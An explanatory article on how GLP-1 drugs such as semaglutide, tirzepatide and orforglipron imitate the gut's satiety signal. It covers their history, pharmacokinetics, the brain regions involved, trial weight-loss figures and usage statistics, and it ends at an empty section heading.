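# GLP-1 drugs as deliberate manipulation of satiety signals

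## What are GLP-1 drugs, and which signal do they imitate?

GLP-1 drugs activate the receptor for glucagon-like peptide-1 (GLP-1), a hormone that the gut releases after eating and that some neurons in the brainstem also make. The best known are semaglutide, which Novo Nordisk sells as Ozempic and Wegovy, and tirzepatide, which Eli Lilly sells as Mounjaro and Zepbound and which also acts on a second hormone receptor. Doctors first prescribed GLP-1 drugs for type 2 diabetes, because GLP-1 lowers blood sugar. They now also prescribe them widely for obesity, because GLP-1 is a satiety signal, which means the body uses it to reduce eating once food has come in. People who take these drugs to lose weight are deliberately using an imitation of that signal to change their own hunger.

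In *You've Lost That Hungry Feeling* (2023), an episode of Gastropod, a podcast on the science and history of food, the software entrepreneur and *Wired* columnist Paul Ford described how the drugs changed his appetite. Before taking them, he said, he was always hungry and always knew where the nearby food was, from the treats in the office to the ice cream in the freezer. He would wake up resolved to eat well and find himself eating compulsively in the evening. If he ate less than his body seemed to demand, he grew so anxious that he would do anything to make it stop. His doctor prescribed Ozempic for type 2 diabetes, not for the hunger, and moved him to Mounjaro after about a year and a modest weight loss. Some two weeks into the weekly Mounjaro injections, Ford noticed that his hunger had quieted and that, when he ordered General Tso's chicken at a Chinese restaurant one afternoon, he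 wanted the broccoli.

Ford said that managing his relationship with food had been the organizing principle of his life for about twenty years. He had tried many ways to want less of it, and a weekly shot did what they had not. The drug activated receptors that normally respond to a meal, whether or not he had eaten one. The signal was therefore false as information about food, but it gave Ford something he had long wanted. He thought the good habits he had forced himself to learn were in him all along, and that he could not get at them until the noise stopped. A less flattering description is wireheading, which means manipulating the signal that is meant to measure success instead of achieving what it measures. Quieting hunger without eating looks, at first sight, like an example.

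### Hunger, satiety and proxy signals

Nick Betley, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, described hunger to Gastropod as the sensations that come when someone has not eaten for a while. He said people feel it whatever their body mass, even when they have ample stores of energy. Hunger is therefore not a gauge of how much food a body needs. Satiation is the fullness that builds during a meal and ends it, while satiety is the fullness that remains afterwards and fades until the next meal. In everyday and much scientific usage, "satiety" means both.

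The brain cannot directly measure what a meal will supply, so it relies on proxy signals. A meal takes minutes but digestion takes hours, and anyone who kept eating until the nutrients reached the blood would eat far too much. An empty stomach contracts and releases ghrelin, a hormone that promotes eating. A full stomach stretches, and nerves signal this to the brain. As partly digested food moves into the small intestine, the gut releases a series of hormones that vary with the amount and kind of food. Betley called the stomach and gut "calorie counters", but their count is imperfect. For example, a liter of water stretches the stomach but contains no energy.

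Fat cells secrete a hormone called leptin, which signals how much energy the body has stored. Its level in the blood falls as the stores run down. In 1949 a researcher at the Jackson Laboratory in Maine noticed a mouse about three times the normal size, and in the mid-1990s a team at Rockefeller University traced the condition to a lack of leptin. Other scientists soon found children with the same deficiency. Since losing leptin causes severe obesity, it looked like the obvious drug for obesity. It failed because extra leptin helps only people who lack it. A hormone can therefore be important to appetite without being an effective drug for most people, so knowing that GLP-1 is a satiety signal would not have been enough to predict that GLP-1 drugs would work.

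### Wanting, liking and food noise

People also eat when they are not hungry, as when they order dessert after a large dinner. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Why Does Ozempic Cure All Diseases?* speculates that there are two reasons to eat, feeling hungry and craving delicious food.

Hunger and craving are both forms of wanting, which is different from liking, the pleasure of having something. Wanting and liking usually occur together, so people find it hard to distinguish them in their own experience, but they can occur separately. A smoker may badly want a cigarette and barely enjoy it, and a convalescent with no appetite may enjoy a bowl of soup once someone serves it. The difference matters for what a person loses by taking a GLP-1 drug. If the drug lowers wanting but not liking, the person gains control over eating and gives up little. If it also lowers liking, the person loses something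 that most people value. Ford's story doesn't show which of these happened to him. He did not want the chicken, but we don't know whether he would have enjoyed it less than before.

Ford did clearly report an end to food noise, the now common name for persistent, intrusive thoughts about food. He said the snacks and the fridge were "always screaming", and then they stopped. At first he noticed the silence rather than a lack of hunger. Food noise is a kind of wanting, but it is not quite the same as hunger, because much of the burden is the attention it takes up. With that attention free, Ford taught himself piano and bought so many synthesizers that he and his spouse talked about stopping. This is one man's account, so it doesn't show how often the drugs have this effect.

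### What GLP-1 does after a meal

*For Weight Loss* (Giang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a review of how GLP-1 drugs work and how chemists might improve them, describes two phases in the release of the hormone GLP-1. The first begins when food stretches the stomach and upper intestine. The stretch activates the vagus nerve, which runs between the gut and the brainstem, and the nerve's activity triggers GLP-1 release. In the second, longer phase, L cells in the lining of the intestine release the hormone as they detect nutrients directly, above all fat and carbohydrate. GLP-1 release thus depends first on the volume of a meal, which is an indirect measure of its nutrients, and only later on the nutrients themselves.

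Once released, GLP-1 prepares the body to deal with a meal. It makes the pancreas release more insulin, which lowers blood sugar, and less glucagon, which raises blood sugar. It slows stomach emptying, so the stomach stays stretched for longer and the eater feels full sooner. It also reduces eating by acting on nerves and the brain. In experiments that removed or blocked GLP-1 receptors in particular brain regions, food intake rose and the normal pattern of meals broke down. This is evidence that the body's own GLP-1 reduces eating, as the drugs do. All of this happens quickly, since enzymes destroy the hormone within minutes.

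A drug that imitates GLP-1 therefore imitates a signal that helps regulate several processes, including appetite. This helps explain why a single molecule can treat both diabetes and obesity. In both cases, it triggers part of the body's response to eating.

### From lizard venom to a daily pill

Physiologists discovered GLP-1 through research on insulin, not appetite. They were trying to identify the incretins, the gut hormones that boost insulin after a meal. In 1969–1970 John Brown, working in Victor Mutt's laboratory in Stockholm, purified the first of them, GIP, from pig intestine. Neutralizing GIP did not abolish the incretin effect, so a second hormone had to exist. In the early 1980s researchers worked out the sequence of proglucagon, the large protein from which the body cuts glucagon, first in anglerfish and then in mammals. The mammalian protein also contained GLP-1, which turned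 out to be a stronger incretin than GIP.

Natural GLP-1 breaks down too fast to serve as a medicine. In the early 1990s, researchers studying the venom of the Gila monster, a North American lizard, found a peptide that shares only about 53% of its sequence with human GLP-1 but fully activates the human receptor and resists the enzyme that destroys the natural hormone. Amylin Pharmaceuticals and Eli Lilly developed a synthetic version, exenatide, and in April 2005 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it as a twice-daily injection for type 2 diabetes. Giang and colleagues write that so many participants in early trials suffered nausea and vomiting that development of this line of drugs nearly ended. Starting patients on a low dose and raising it gradually made the drugs tolerable, and doctors still do this.

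Later drugs needed fewer injections. Novo Nordisk's chemists made liraglutide by attaching a fatty acid to GLP-1 so that the molecule would bind to a protein in the blood. The FDA approved liraglutide, a daily injection, for diabetes in 2010 and, in a larger dose, for weight loss in 2014. Semaglutide, a weekly injection that refines the same design, was approved for diabetes in 2017. Astral Codex Ten notes that the use for weight loss was partly an accident, since patients were losing weight before anyone understood why. Tirzepatide is a single molecule that activates both the GLP-1 receptor and the receptor for GIP, the older incretin. *Use of Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Medications and Modified Medication Use Among Adults* (Goodman, 2026), a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, attributes a substantial increase in prescriptions to the FDA's approvals of semaglutide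 in 2021 and tirzepatide in 2023 for weight management.

Since late 2025, regulators have approved GLP-1 pills and larger doses. The US approved a pill form of Wegovy in December 2025 (Washington Examiner, *FDA greenlights higher-dose GLP-1 obesity shots*, 2026). The following month, the British regulator raised the maximum weekly dose of injected semaglutide from 2.4 mg to 7.2 mg, but only for people with a body mass index of 30 or more (MHRA, *Medicines regulator approves up to 7.2mg dose of semaglutide (Wegovy)*, 2026). The FDA approved the same dose in March 2026 under the name Wegovy HD. In April, the FDA (2026) approved orforglipron, which Eli Lilly sells as Foundayo, for use alongside diet and exercise by adults with obesity and overweight adults with at least one related condition. Orforglipron is a small synthetic molecule instead of a peptide, and patients swallow it once a day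 without having to fast first. Most recently, Novo Nordisk announced the approval of a 25 mg Ozempic pill for type 2 diabetes on December 3, 2026 (Morningstar, *Novo Nordisk Gets U.S. Approval For Higher Dose Ozempic Pill*, 2026).

Two more drugs are nearing approval. Retatrutide activates the GLP-1, GIP and glucagon receptors. No regulator had approved it as of October 2026, according to Eli Lilly's *What to know about retatrutide* (2026). CagriSema combines semaglutide with a compound that imitates amylin, another satiety hormone. In mid-November, Novo Nordisk expected a US decision on it before the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Novo Nordisk Reports Physical Function Gains in CagriSema Analysis*.

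### How much weight people lose

The figures below come from the main placebo-controlled trials in adults with obesity or overweight. Giang and colleagues compiled the figures for the older drugs. AJMC's *Higher-Dose Semaglutide Approved Under New FDA Accelerated Review Process* (2026) reports the result for the larger dose of semaglutide, and ChemXplore's *FDA approves Lilly's Foundayo (orforglipron), oral GLP‑1 for anytime dosing* reports the result for orforglipron.

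| Drug and dose | Length of trial | Average weight loss on the drug | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liraglutide, 3 mg daily | 56 weeks | 7.9% | Giang and colleagues |
| Semaglutide, 2.4 mg weekly | 68 weeks | 14.9% | Giang and colleagues |
| Semaglutide, 7.2 mg weekly | 72 weeks | 18.7% | AJMC |
| Tirzepatide, 15 mg weekly | 72 weeks | 20.9% | Giang and colleagues |
| Orforglipron, daily pill | 72 weeks | 11.1% | ChemXplore |

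These figures are for total weight loss, which includes lean mass as well as fat, and the drugs did not cause all of it. People on placebo lost 3.9% in the trial of high-dose semaglutide and 2.1% in the orforglipron trial. Comparisons between rows are also rough, because the trials enrolled different people. Diabetes makes a large difference, for example. People who also had type 2 diabetes lost 14.7% on the same dose of tirzepatide over the same 72 weeks. Allowing for these differences, the two semaglutide rows suggest diminishing returns, since three times the dose went with less than four extra percentage points of weight loss.

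Retatrutide would rank first in the table, but reports differ on its effect. Eli Lilly's first announcement gave an average weight loss of 28.3% over 80 weeks at the highest dose, while Live Well News' *Top-dose retatrutide cut body weight 25% over 80 weeks* (2026) gives 25% for the same 2,339-person trial. Different ways of counting participants may explain the gap. ChemXplore similarly gives two figures for orforglipron, 12.4% for the highest dose and 11.1% for all treated participants. Either figure for retatrutide is more than three times the weight loss with liraglutide.

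### How many people take them

Surveys of American adults give somewhat different estimates of GLP-1 use because their questions differ. Goodman found that about one in ten had used a GLP-1 drug for any purpose in the year before a survey in July and August 2025. A November 2025 poll by KFF, a health policy research organization, found that 12% were taking one for any purpose and 18% had ever done so. Gallup asks only about weight loss. Witters, in Gallup's *In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High* (2026), reported that 15% had ever tried the drugs for that purpose. Current users made up 11%, up from 3% in 2024, according to HealthDay's *Use Hits Record High as Medicare Opens Access to Weight Loss Drugs* (2026). About 40% of American adults have obesity, so use could grow, but price is one of the things limiting it. Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older Americans, normally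 excludes weight-loss drugs, but since July 2026 a temporary program has offered some of them to eligible members for $50 a month.

About one in five users in Goodman's data took a compounded version, a pharmacy-made copy that the FDA does not review for safety, effectiveness or quality. About two in five used the drug differently from how their doctor had prescribed it, often citing cost or availability, so the strength of the signal they receive depends partly on what they can afford.

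## How does the drug's signal differ from the one a meal sends?

After a meal, the gut's own GLP-1 rises for two or three hours and acts mostly on nerve endings close to the cells that release it. Semaglutide, injected weekly, lasts much longer and stays in the blood day and night, whether or not the person has eaten. It activates the same receptor, but in more places and probably more strongly.

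### From the gut to the vagus nerve

The L cells that release GLP-1 have one end exposed to passing food. *GLP-1 based therapy of obesity and type 2 diabetes* (Holst, 2026) describes how they respond to sugar. Transporters on the exposed end carry glucose into the cell along with sodium ions. The sodium changes the voltage across the cell's membrane, calcium probably flows in, and the cell releases stored GLP-1 from its opposite end into the tissue beneath. L cells are most common in the lower intestine, but nutrients in the upper part probably trigger most of the normal response to a meal.

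The hormone then has little time to act. An enzyme called DPP-4, which lines the capillaries that drain the gut, inactivates it by cutting off its first two amino acids. Only about a quarter of the hormone reaches the vein to the liver intact, according to the review *Bile Acid Signaling Pathways from the Enterohepatic Circulation*, and about half of that gets past the liver. In the general circulation, half of what remains disappears about every two minutes.

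Holst thinks GLP-1 in the general circulation very probably does little after an ordinary meal. Newly released GLP-1 probably acts on nearby endings of the vagus nerve before the enzyme DPP-4 destroys the hormone, and the nerve carries the signal to the brainstem. In rats, a meal of ordinary chow raised GLP-1 in the vein that carries blood from the gut to the liver, but not in the large vein that returns blood to the heart. Cutting the vagus nerve stops GLP-1 from slowing the stomach, and in people GLP-1 reduces eating only if the nerve is intact.

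Diabetes drugs called DPP-4 inhibitors block the enzyme and so raise the level of intact GLP-1 in the blood, yet they hardly affect body weight. This fits the idea that the hormone acts on appetite before it reaches the blood, but Holst mentions two other possible reasons. The rise may be too small to affect appetite, and L cells also release a satiety hormone called PYY, which DPP-4 must convert into the form that reduces eating.

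It is also unclear how the signal gets from the L cell to the nerve. *Adenosine triphosphate is co-secreted with glucagon-like peptide-1 to modulate intestinal enterocytes* cites research in which the vagal neurons with GLP-1 receptors mostly served stomach muscle and responded to stretch, not to chemicals in the upper intestine. GLP-1 may instead act through neighboring gut cells that release serotonin. L cells also release ATP, best known as the cell's fuel, which strongly activates vagal neurons. GLP-1 from a meal is therefore part of a local, short-lived mixture of signals.

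### The brain's own GLP-1

The brainstem neurons that make GLP-1 have their cell bodies in and around the nucleus of the solitary tract, where vagal signals from the gut arrive. They release GLP-1 as a neurotransmitter in many regions of the brain. Stretching the stomach activates them, but GLP-1 from the gut does not seem to act on them directly. Holst thinks most GLP-1 receptors in the brain probably respond to GLP-1 from these neurons.

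The body therefore uses GLP-1 in two largely separate systems, and an injected drug doesn't closely copy either. From the blood, the drug can activate some brain receptors that the gut's GLP-1 probably reaches only after a very large meal, or in people whose stomachs empty unusually fast.

### How semaglutide lasts a week

To make a weekly drug, chemists had to protect GLP-1 from both DPP-4 and the kidneys. Knudsen and Lau (2019), in *The Discovery and Development of Liraglutide and Semaglutide*, explain how they and their colleagues at Novo Nordisk did it. DPP-4 can cut GLP-1 because GLP-1's second amino acid is alanine. The Gila monster's peptide has glycine there, but putting glycine into GLP-1 made it bind the receptor less strongly. Aminoisobutyric acid, a less common amino acid, protected GLP-1 without weakening its binding. In a test tube, semaglutide withstood DPP-4 for 24 hours,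 while natural GLP-1 lost half its activity within minutes, according to *Semaglutide from Bench to Bedside*.

That change alone would not have made a usable medicine, because the kidneys clear such a small molecule so fast that versions of GLP-1 with only this kind of protection have a half-life of about five minutes. The chemists therefore attached a chain of 18 carbon atoms with an acid group at each end. The chain sticks to albumin, an abundant blood protein that stays in circulation for weeks, and detaches from time to time.

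Knudsen and Lau write that, in theory, only drug molecules free of albumin could activate the receptor, so binding albumin more tightly would make the drug last longer but work less well. The team tried chains of different lengths, and different links between the chain and the peptide, until one combination both bound albumin strongly and was highly potent. The resulting half-life is about a week, compared with about 12 hours for liraglutide and two hours for injected exenatide.

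### How strong the signal is

Judged by blood concentration, the drug's signal appears thousands of times stronger than the natural one. The FDA label for Wegovy gives an average semaglutide level of about 75 nanomoles per liter, or 75,000 picomoles per liter (pM), on the 2.4 mg weekly dose. *Dissecting the Physiology and Pathophysiology of Glucagon-Like Peptide-1* puts intact GLP-1 at around 5 pM in fasting healthy people. After a glucose drink, it peaks at less than 10 pM and returns to its starting level within 150 minutes.

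This comparison is misleading because albumin holds more than 99% of the semaglutide at any moment. The fair comparison is between free drug and free hormone, but the free drug level could be anything below 750 pM. At AstraZeneca, Boianelli, Nordell and colleagues (2024) narrowed that range in *Establishing a Relationship between In Vitro Potency in Cell-Based Assays*. They exposed hamster cells carrying the human GLP-1 receptor to semaglutide and to GLP-1, and measured the concentration of each that gave half the maximum response. Without albumin, this was 0.9 pM for semaglutide and 1.8 pM for GLP-1. With as much albumin as human blood contains, it was 3,400 pM for semaglutide. If albumin explains the whole difference, only about one semaglutide molecule in 3,700 is free, which is roughly 20 pM in the blood of someone on the 2.4 mg dose.

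| | Gut GLP-1 at its peak | Semaglutide, 2.4 mg weekly |
|---|---|---|
| Total level in the blood | under 10 pM | about 75,000 pM |
| Estimated free level | under 10 pM | about 20 pM |
| Level needed for half the maximum response, with albumin | 4.5 pM | 3,400 pM |
| Total level divided by level needed | about 2 | about 22 |

Based on the last row, the drug's signal in the blood is about ten times as strong as the natural peak. On the 7.2 mg dose, which gives an average level of 230,000 pM, it would be about thirty times as strong.

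These ratios are rough. The AstraZeneca measurements for semaglutide with albumin varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2,200 pM around an average of 3,400 pM. Estimates of the natural hormone vary even more, partly because many tests do not distinguish intact GLP-1 from its inactive breakdown products. *Safety, tolerability, pharmacokinetics and pharmacokinetic-pharmacodynamic modeling of cetagliptin* reports a peak response of only about 3 pM in four people with type 2 diabetes taking a placebo. *The Multifaceted Nature of GLP-1* (Kowalska, El-Mallul and colleagues, 2026) gives 5–15 pM before a meal and up to three or even five times as much after it. At the top of that range, 75 pM, the natural peak would be nearly as strong as the drug's signal on the 2.4 mg dose.

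The hamster cells also have unusually many receptors, which makes them more sensitive than most cells in the body. In a line of human pancreatic cells with a natural number of receptors, Boianelli and colleagues found that GLP-1 reached half its maximum effect at 136 pM, far above its usual level in the blood. This supports Holst's view that the natural hormone acts mainly near the gut. Blood tests also don't measure the concentration beside the L cells, where the natural signal is strongest. By most of these figures, the drug is supraphysiological in the general circulation, but it may not be at the nerve endings where the gut's own GLP-1 acts. It is much more certain that the drug's signal lasts longer than a meal's.

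### Twenty-one meals and one injection

GLP-1 has a half-life of two minutes, so after twenty minutes, or ten half-lives, about a thousandth of it remains. The GLP-1 in someone's blood at any moment therefore comes almost entirely from the last few minutes of release, and the level falls almost at once when the L cells stop releasing it.

Unlike the signal from a meal, semaglutide accumulates. If each weekly injection adds one unit to the blood and half of the total disappears by the next injection, the level just after each injection is 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2, while the level just before the next one approaches 1. Once the pattern settles, the lowest level of the week is half the highest. After five weeks on the same dose, the level is within about 3% of this steady state, though each increase in dose starts the climb again. The actual swing is a little smaller because the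 drug is absorbed slowly from under the skin and peaks one to three days after the injection. After the last dose, it stays in the blood for another five to seven weeks.

Someone who eats three times a day has 21 meals between weekly injections. If lunch and dinner are five hours apart, the semaglutide level falls by about 2% between them, and it falls by the same amount if the person skips lunch or eats twice as much. The drug's signal therefore carries almost no information about eating. A doctor who measured it could estimate the dose and perhaps the day of the last injection, but not whether the patient had eaten breakfast.

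Wegovy pills don't restore the connection to meals. People take them daily, but the drug has the same long half-life once it is in the blood, so only about 9% of it disappears each day. Twice-daily exenatide did keep a loose link to eating because people injected it before meals. Boianelli and colleagues estimate that its highest level was 19 times its lowest, compared with two times or less for semaglutide. The longer half-life that let patients inject less often also removed what remained of that link.

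### Signals that still follow meals

Other satiety signals, including the stretch of the stomach, still rise and fall with food. *Gut sensing of food ingredients and interoception‐mediated regulation of feeding* describes several hormones that also affect the vagus nerve. Ghrelin falls after a meal, while PYY, insulin and another gut hormone called cholecystokinin rise. Semaglutide adds a constant background signal to these without replacing them, so a person taking the drug should still feel fuller after lunch than before.

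However, the drug distorts some of these signals because it slows stomach emptying, as natural GLP-1 does. This prolongs the stretch and makes nutrients reach the intestine more gradually, so hormones that respond to those nutrients should rise later and less sharply. A trial reported in *Effects of exenatide twice daily versus sitagliptin on 24-h glucose* fits this account. Participants took exenatide for four weeks and sitagliptin, a DPP-4 inhibitor, for another four, in random order. After a test breakfast, their own intact GLP-1 was higher on sitagliptin, and lower on exenatide, than at the start of the trial. Insulin was also lower on exenatide at some points after the meal. Slower emptying is not the only possible cause. The effect may also be smaller with semaglutide, since slowed emptying accounted for almost all of the clinical effect of twice-daily exenatide.

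The slowing also seems to fade partly as treatment continues. Astral Codex Ten calls the drugs' effects outside the brain "short-lived", but gives no source. Some slowing probably persists. In tests described on the FDA label, people who had reached a steady level of oral semaglutide took other medicines by mouth. Their total exposure to levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, was 33% higher than without semaglutide, but several other medicines, including metformin and digoxin, showed no clinically significant change. This indirect evidence is consistent with a modest remaining delay.

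If the slowing fades, the stomach and intestine should go back to signaling meals more normally, while the constant signal from the drug remains. The drug's other effects do not seem to wear off in the same way. In a 2002 study that Holst describes, people with type 2 diabetes received a continuous infusion of natural GLP-1 for six weeks. Their blood sugar control improved and they lost weight, with no sign that their bodies were getting used to the hormone. People on semaglutide keep losing weight for a year or more, so a delay in stomach emptying that fades is unlikely to be the main reason they eat less.

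## Where in the brain do the drugs reduce hunger and the desire for food?

GLP-1 drugs reduce eating mainly by acting on the brain. *Neuronal GLP1R mediates liraglutide's anorectic but not glucose-lowering effect* (Sisley, Gutierrez-Aguilar and colleagues, 2014) compared ordinary mice with mice bred to have far fewer GLP-1 receptors either in the brain or on the vagus nerve. After five weeks on a high-fat diet, the mice received liraglutide daily for 15 days. Those with few receptors on the vagus nerve lost about as much weight as ordinary mice. Those with few receptors in the brain lost much less, and over the last seven days the drug did not reduce how much they ate. It still lowered their blood sugar, so the drug was active in their bodies.

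The gut's own GLP-1, by contrast, seems to reduce eating through the vagus nerve. Knudsen and Lau report that liraglutide caused as much weight loss in animals with a severed vagus nerve as in others. But dulaglutide, a weekly drug with a much larger molecule, worked slightly less well in mice without vagal receptors, according to *GLP-1 physiology and pharmacology along the gut-brain axis* (Beutler, 2026).

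The gut's GLP-1 also has surprisingly little influence on weight. Beutler describes mice whose guts could not make the hormone. They had almost none in their blood, yet they ate normal amounts and weighed the same as other mice. In people, drugs that block the GLP-1 receptor did not increase how much they ate after a standard meal. Other satiety signals may compensate. Yet long-lasting imitations of GLP-1 cause large weight losses. This is almost the reverse of leptin, which is essential for a normal weight but failed as a general obesity drug.

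### Getting into the brain

The cells lining most of the brain's blood vessels form a tight seal, the blood–brain barrier, which keeps out most large molecules. Buller and Blouet point out in *Brain access of incretins and incretin receptor agonists to their central targets* (2024) that most brain cells with receptors for GLP-1 or GIP lie behind this barrier. The exceptions are in or near a few small regions with leaky capillaries, called circumventricular organs. These include the area postrema in the brainstem and the median eminence at the base of the hypothalamus, a region that helps control hunger.

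Knudsen and Lau's team attached a fluorescent label to liraglutide, injected it under the skin of mice and imaged their brains. The drug appeared in the circumventricular organs and in parts of the hypothalamus that it could have reached only by crossing the blood-brain barrier. It did not enter in the same way in mice without GLP-1 receptors, so the receptor seems to help carry it in. Cells called tanycytes, which line part of the brain's fluid-filled cavities, provide one route. The review *GLP-1 Receptor Agonists at the Crossroads of Circadian Biology* describes experiments in which disrupting this route eliminated liraglutide's effects on eating and weight.

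Semaglutide also affects brain regions it doesn't enter. In rodents, it entered the brainstem, the hypothalamus and the septal nucleus, a region in the forebrain, but a marker of nerve activity rose in ten areas. According to *Semaglutide in Cardiometabolic Diseases*, some of these, including the central amygdala, responded only because other neurons activated them. A map of where the drug goes therefore can't show which neurons cause the weight loss. To find that out, researchers have to switch neurons or receptors on and off in one region at a time.

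### Satiety and nausea in the hindbrain

Researchers have focused most on two neighboring parts of the hindbrain. The area postrema detects toxins and other substances in the blood and can trigger nausea and vomiting. The nucleus of the solitary tract (NTS) receives vagal signals from the gut and lies mostly behind the blood–brain barrier. Both contain neurons with GLP-1 receptors. Most people who take GLP-1 drugs have gastrointestinal side effects such as nausea, so one concern is that the drugs reduce eating by making people feel slightly sick.

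Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociable hindbrain GLP1R circuits for satiety and aversion*, tested whether satiety and aversion depend on the same neurons. In obese mice, destroying the neurons with GLP-1 receptors in the hindbrain prevented semaglutide from causing weight loss, but destroying those in the arcuate nucleus of the hypothalamus or the vagus nerve did not. The researchers then used a microscope to watch individual hindbrain neurons in living mice. Most responded either to nutrients or to unpleasant stimuli. Only about 6–12% responded to both, according to the review *The agony and the efficacy*.

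The team then activated each group of neurons artificially. Mice can't vomit, so researchers usually test for nausea by giving them a new flavor along with the treatment and seeing whether they avoid that flavor later. Activating either group made the mice eat less, but only the area postrema neurons made them avoid the flavor. The two groups send signals to different parts of the brain. When the researchers inhibited the aversion pathway, GLP-1 drugs still reduced eating. So in mice, appetite can fall without signs of nausea.

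This made the NTS look like a promising target for drugs that cause weight loss without nausea. Yacawych, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that idea over a longer period in *A single dorsal vagal complex circuit mediates the aversive and anorectic responses*. They took mice with no working GLP-1 receptors and restored the receptor in either the area postrema or the NTS. A single dose of liraglutide cut eating over the next four hours by about 80% in ordinary mice, 60% in the area postrema group and 35% in the NTS group. With repeated doses, the area postrema group lost weight but the NTS group did not. Semaglutide and tirzepatide produced the same pattern, although tirzepatide worked less well in the area postrema group than in ordinary mice.

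The table shows how three of their experiments compare.

| Experiment in mice | Area postrema | NTS |
|---|---|---|
| Activating the neurons | Ate less, and later avoided the food | Ate less, but did not avoid the food |
| Silencing the neurons, with no drug | No detectable change in eating or weight | Ate about 25% more on a high-fat diet |
| Restoring the receptor only there, then giving repeated doses of liraglutide | Lost about as much weight as ordinary mice | Lost no more weight than mice without the receptor |

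In these mice, NTS neurons helped limit ordinary eating, while the drugs caused weight loss through area postrema neurons that had no detectable role in ordinary eating. So the drug's signal differs from a meal's in where it acts in the brain as well as how long it lasts. The drugs may have done so little through the NTS because they did not reach it easily. Adding more receptors there did not help, and Yacawych and colleagues suggest that a drug that entered the brain more easily might work better through these neurons.

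They also conclude that the drugs' effects on nausea and weight can't be separated in the brain's circuits. That seems too strong, because the area postrema contains several kinds of neuron. In Huang and colleagues' recordings, 41% of its neurons with GLP-1 receptors responded to nutrients in the stomach, and these were different neurons from the ones that responded to a gut irritant. Lopez-Cruz, Figueredo Burgos and colleagues (2026), in *Functional segregation of body-brain signals in the area postrema*, also attribute much of the satiety from GLP-1 drugs to this region. The drugs could activate separate, neighboring neurons for satiety and nausea.

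Other neurons may then pass on the satiety effect. In *Brainstem BDNF neurons are downstream of GFRAL/GLP1R signalling*, Feetham, Collabolletta and colleagues (2024) found a group of NTS neurons that are necessary for exendin-4 to reduce weight in mice and are separate from the known aversion pathway. Exendin-4 is the Gila monster peptide on which exenatide is based.

Patients' experience also suggests that nausea does not fully explain the weight loss. People who report more nausea and vomiting tend to lose more weight, but some lose weight without side effects, and many describe feeling full for longer. Side effects usually ease with time, while the weight loss continues.

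### Hunger neurons in the hypothalamus

The arcuate nucleus, next to the median eminence, contains AgRP neurons, which promote hunger, and POMC neurons, which suppress it. *The arcuate nucleus mediates GLP-1 receptor agonist liraglutide-dependent weight loss* (Secher, Jelsing and colleagues, 2014) reported that liraglutide entered POMC neurons in mice. In slices of mouse brain, GLP-1 stimulated POMC neurons directly and inhibited AgRP neurons through other neurons. The team concluded that liraglutide probably caused weight loss through the POMC neurons.

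Later evidence mostly goes against that conclusion. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, mice without the arcuate neurons that carry the receptor still lost weight on semaglutide. In other experiments, deleting the receptor throughout the hypothalamus also made little difference. Infusing a receptor blocker into the arcuate nucleus did greatly weaken liraglutide's effect on weight, but the blocker may have spread to neighboring areas.

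AgRP neurons could still matter even if the drug first acts elsewhere. Stimulating them in mice partly overcame the loss of appetite from exendin-4. Beutler suggests they might also help explain why weight loss lasts. People who lose weight by dieting usually become hungrier, whereas people on semaglutide do not, even after losing a lot. Prolonged fasting activates AgRP neurons and GLP-1 drugs inhibit them, so the drugs may be suppressing the hunger that would otherwise follow weight loss. Nobody has yet established this in people.

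Other regions probably contribute too. When Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *GLP-1R–positive neurons in the lateral septum*, reduced the number of GLP-1 receptors in the lateral septum of mice, liraglutide caused less weight loss. The effect on eating was small, so the septum seems to add to what the hindbrain does.

### Dopamine and palatable food

A drug could also reduce eating by making tempting food less attractive. The mesolimbic pathway runs from the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain, to the nucleus accumbens, in the forebrain. Neurons in this pathway release dopamine, which affects how strongly an animal pursues a reward and is more closely linked to wanting the reward than to liking it. Both regions contain GLP-1 receptors, and rats ate larger amounts of palatable food when researchers blocked the receptors in either one. Giang and colleagues write that GLP-1 acting in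 this pathway reduces how much palatable food animals eat, but not how much bland chow. If GLP-1 only reduced hunger there, the animals should eat less of both.

These experiments show what GLP-1 can do in the mesolimbic pathway, but not that an injection under the skin has the same effect. Beutler writes that single doses of liraglutide and semaglutide do not reach most deep brain regions. Any effect of the injected drugs on dopamine might therefore start in the hindbrain or hypothalamus and reach the pathway through other neurons.

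The drugs do not simply lower dopamine activity. *Curbing the appetites and restoring the capacity for satisfaction* (Krupa, 2025) discusses an experiment in which mice learned that a cue predicted sugar. Semaglutide reduced their appetite but did not change the activity of dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area during the cue, and the activity was higher than without the drug when the mice collected the sugar. If dopamine during the cue reflects wanting, this experiment provides no evidence that semaglutide reduced wanting through these neurons.

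### The new pills and eating for pleasure

In 2026, Ali Güler's group at the University of Virginia published a study in *Nature* of two small-molecule GLP-1 drugs, orforglipron and danuglipron. Such drugs barely activate the ordinary mouse GLP-1 receptor, so the researchers edited the mice's genes to make the receptor more like the human one (NIH, *Oral small-molecule GLP-1 drugs penetrate deep into the brain to suppress cravings*, 2026). They then gave the mice one of the drugs and looked for brain regions that became more active.

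The drugs activated the familiar regions and also the central amygdala, which helps process emotion and desire and lies deeper in the brain than scientists had thought GLP-1 drugs could directly reach. Further experiments showed that, once active, the central amygdala reduced dopamine release in the reward system while the mice ate for pleasure rather than from hunger. UVA describes the circuit as running from the hindbrain to the central amygdala and on to dopamine-producing neurons. Güler interprets this to mean that the drugs act on the system "that makes you want the cake" as well as the one that makes people feel full.

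Semaglutide also activates the central amygdala in rodents, apparently through other neurons. The study's new finding is a link between the two drugs' activation of this region and lower dopamine during eating for pleasure. One of the two, orforglipron, is now on sale as Foundayo, but the study doesn't establish that it has this effect in people. The finding also can't simply be extended to the Wegovy and Ozempic pills, because they contain semaglutide, a peptide.

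A mouse might lose interest in treats because it feels sick, which complicates the interpretation here as well. The central amygdala receives signals from a hindbrain circuit that researchers often call an aversion pathway, according to *Novel neural pathways targeted by GLP-1R agonists and bariatric surgery*. In *Anatomical evidence links the stomach to the central amygdala*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) link the action of GLP-1 drugs in this region to both eating and nausea-like behavior in male mice. UVA reports that some of the compounds reduced food motivation with less discomfort than others, which suggests that nausea is not the only cause.

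### What people want to eat

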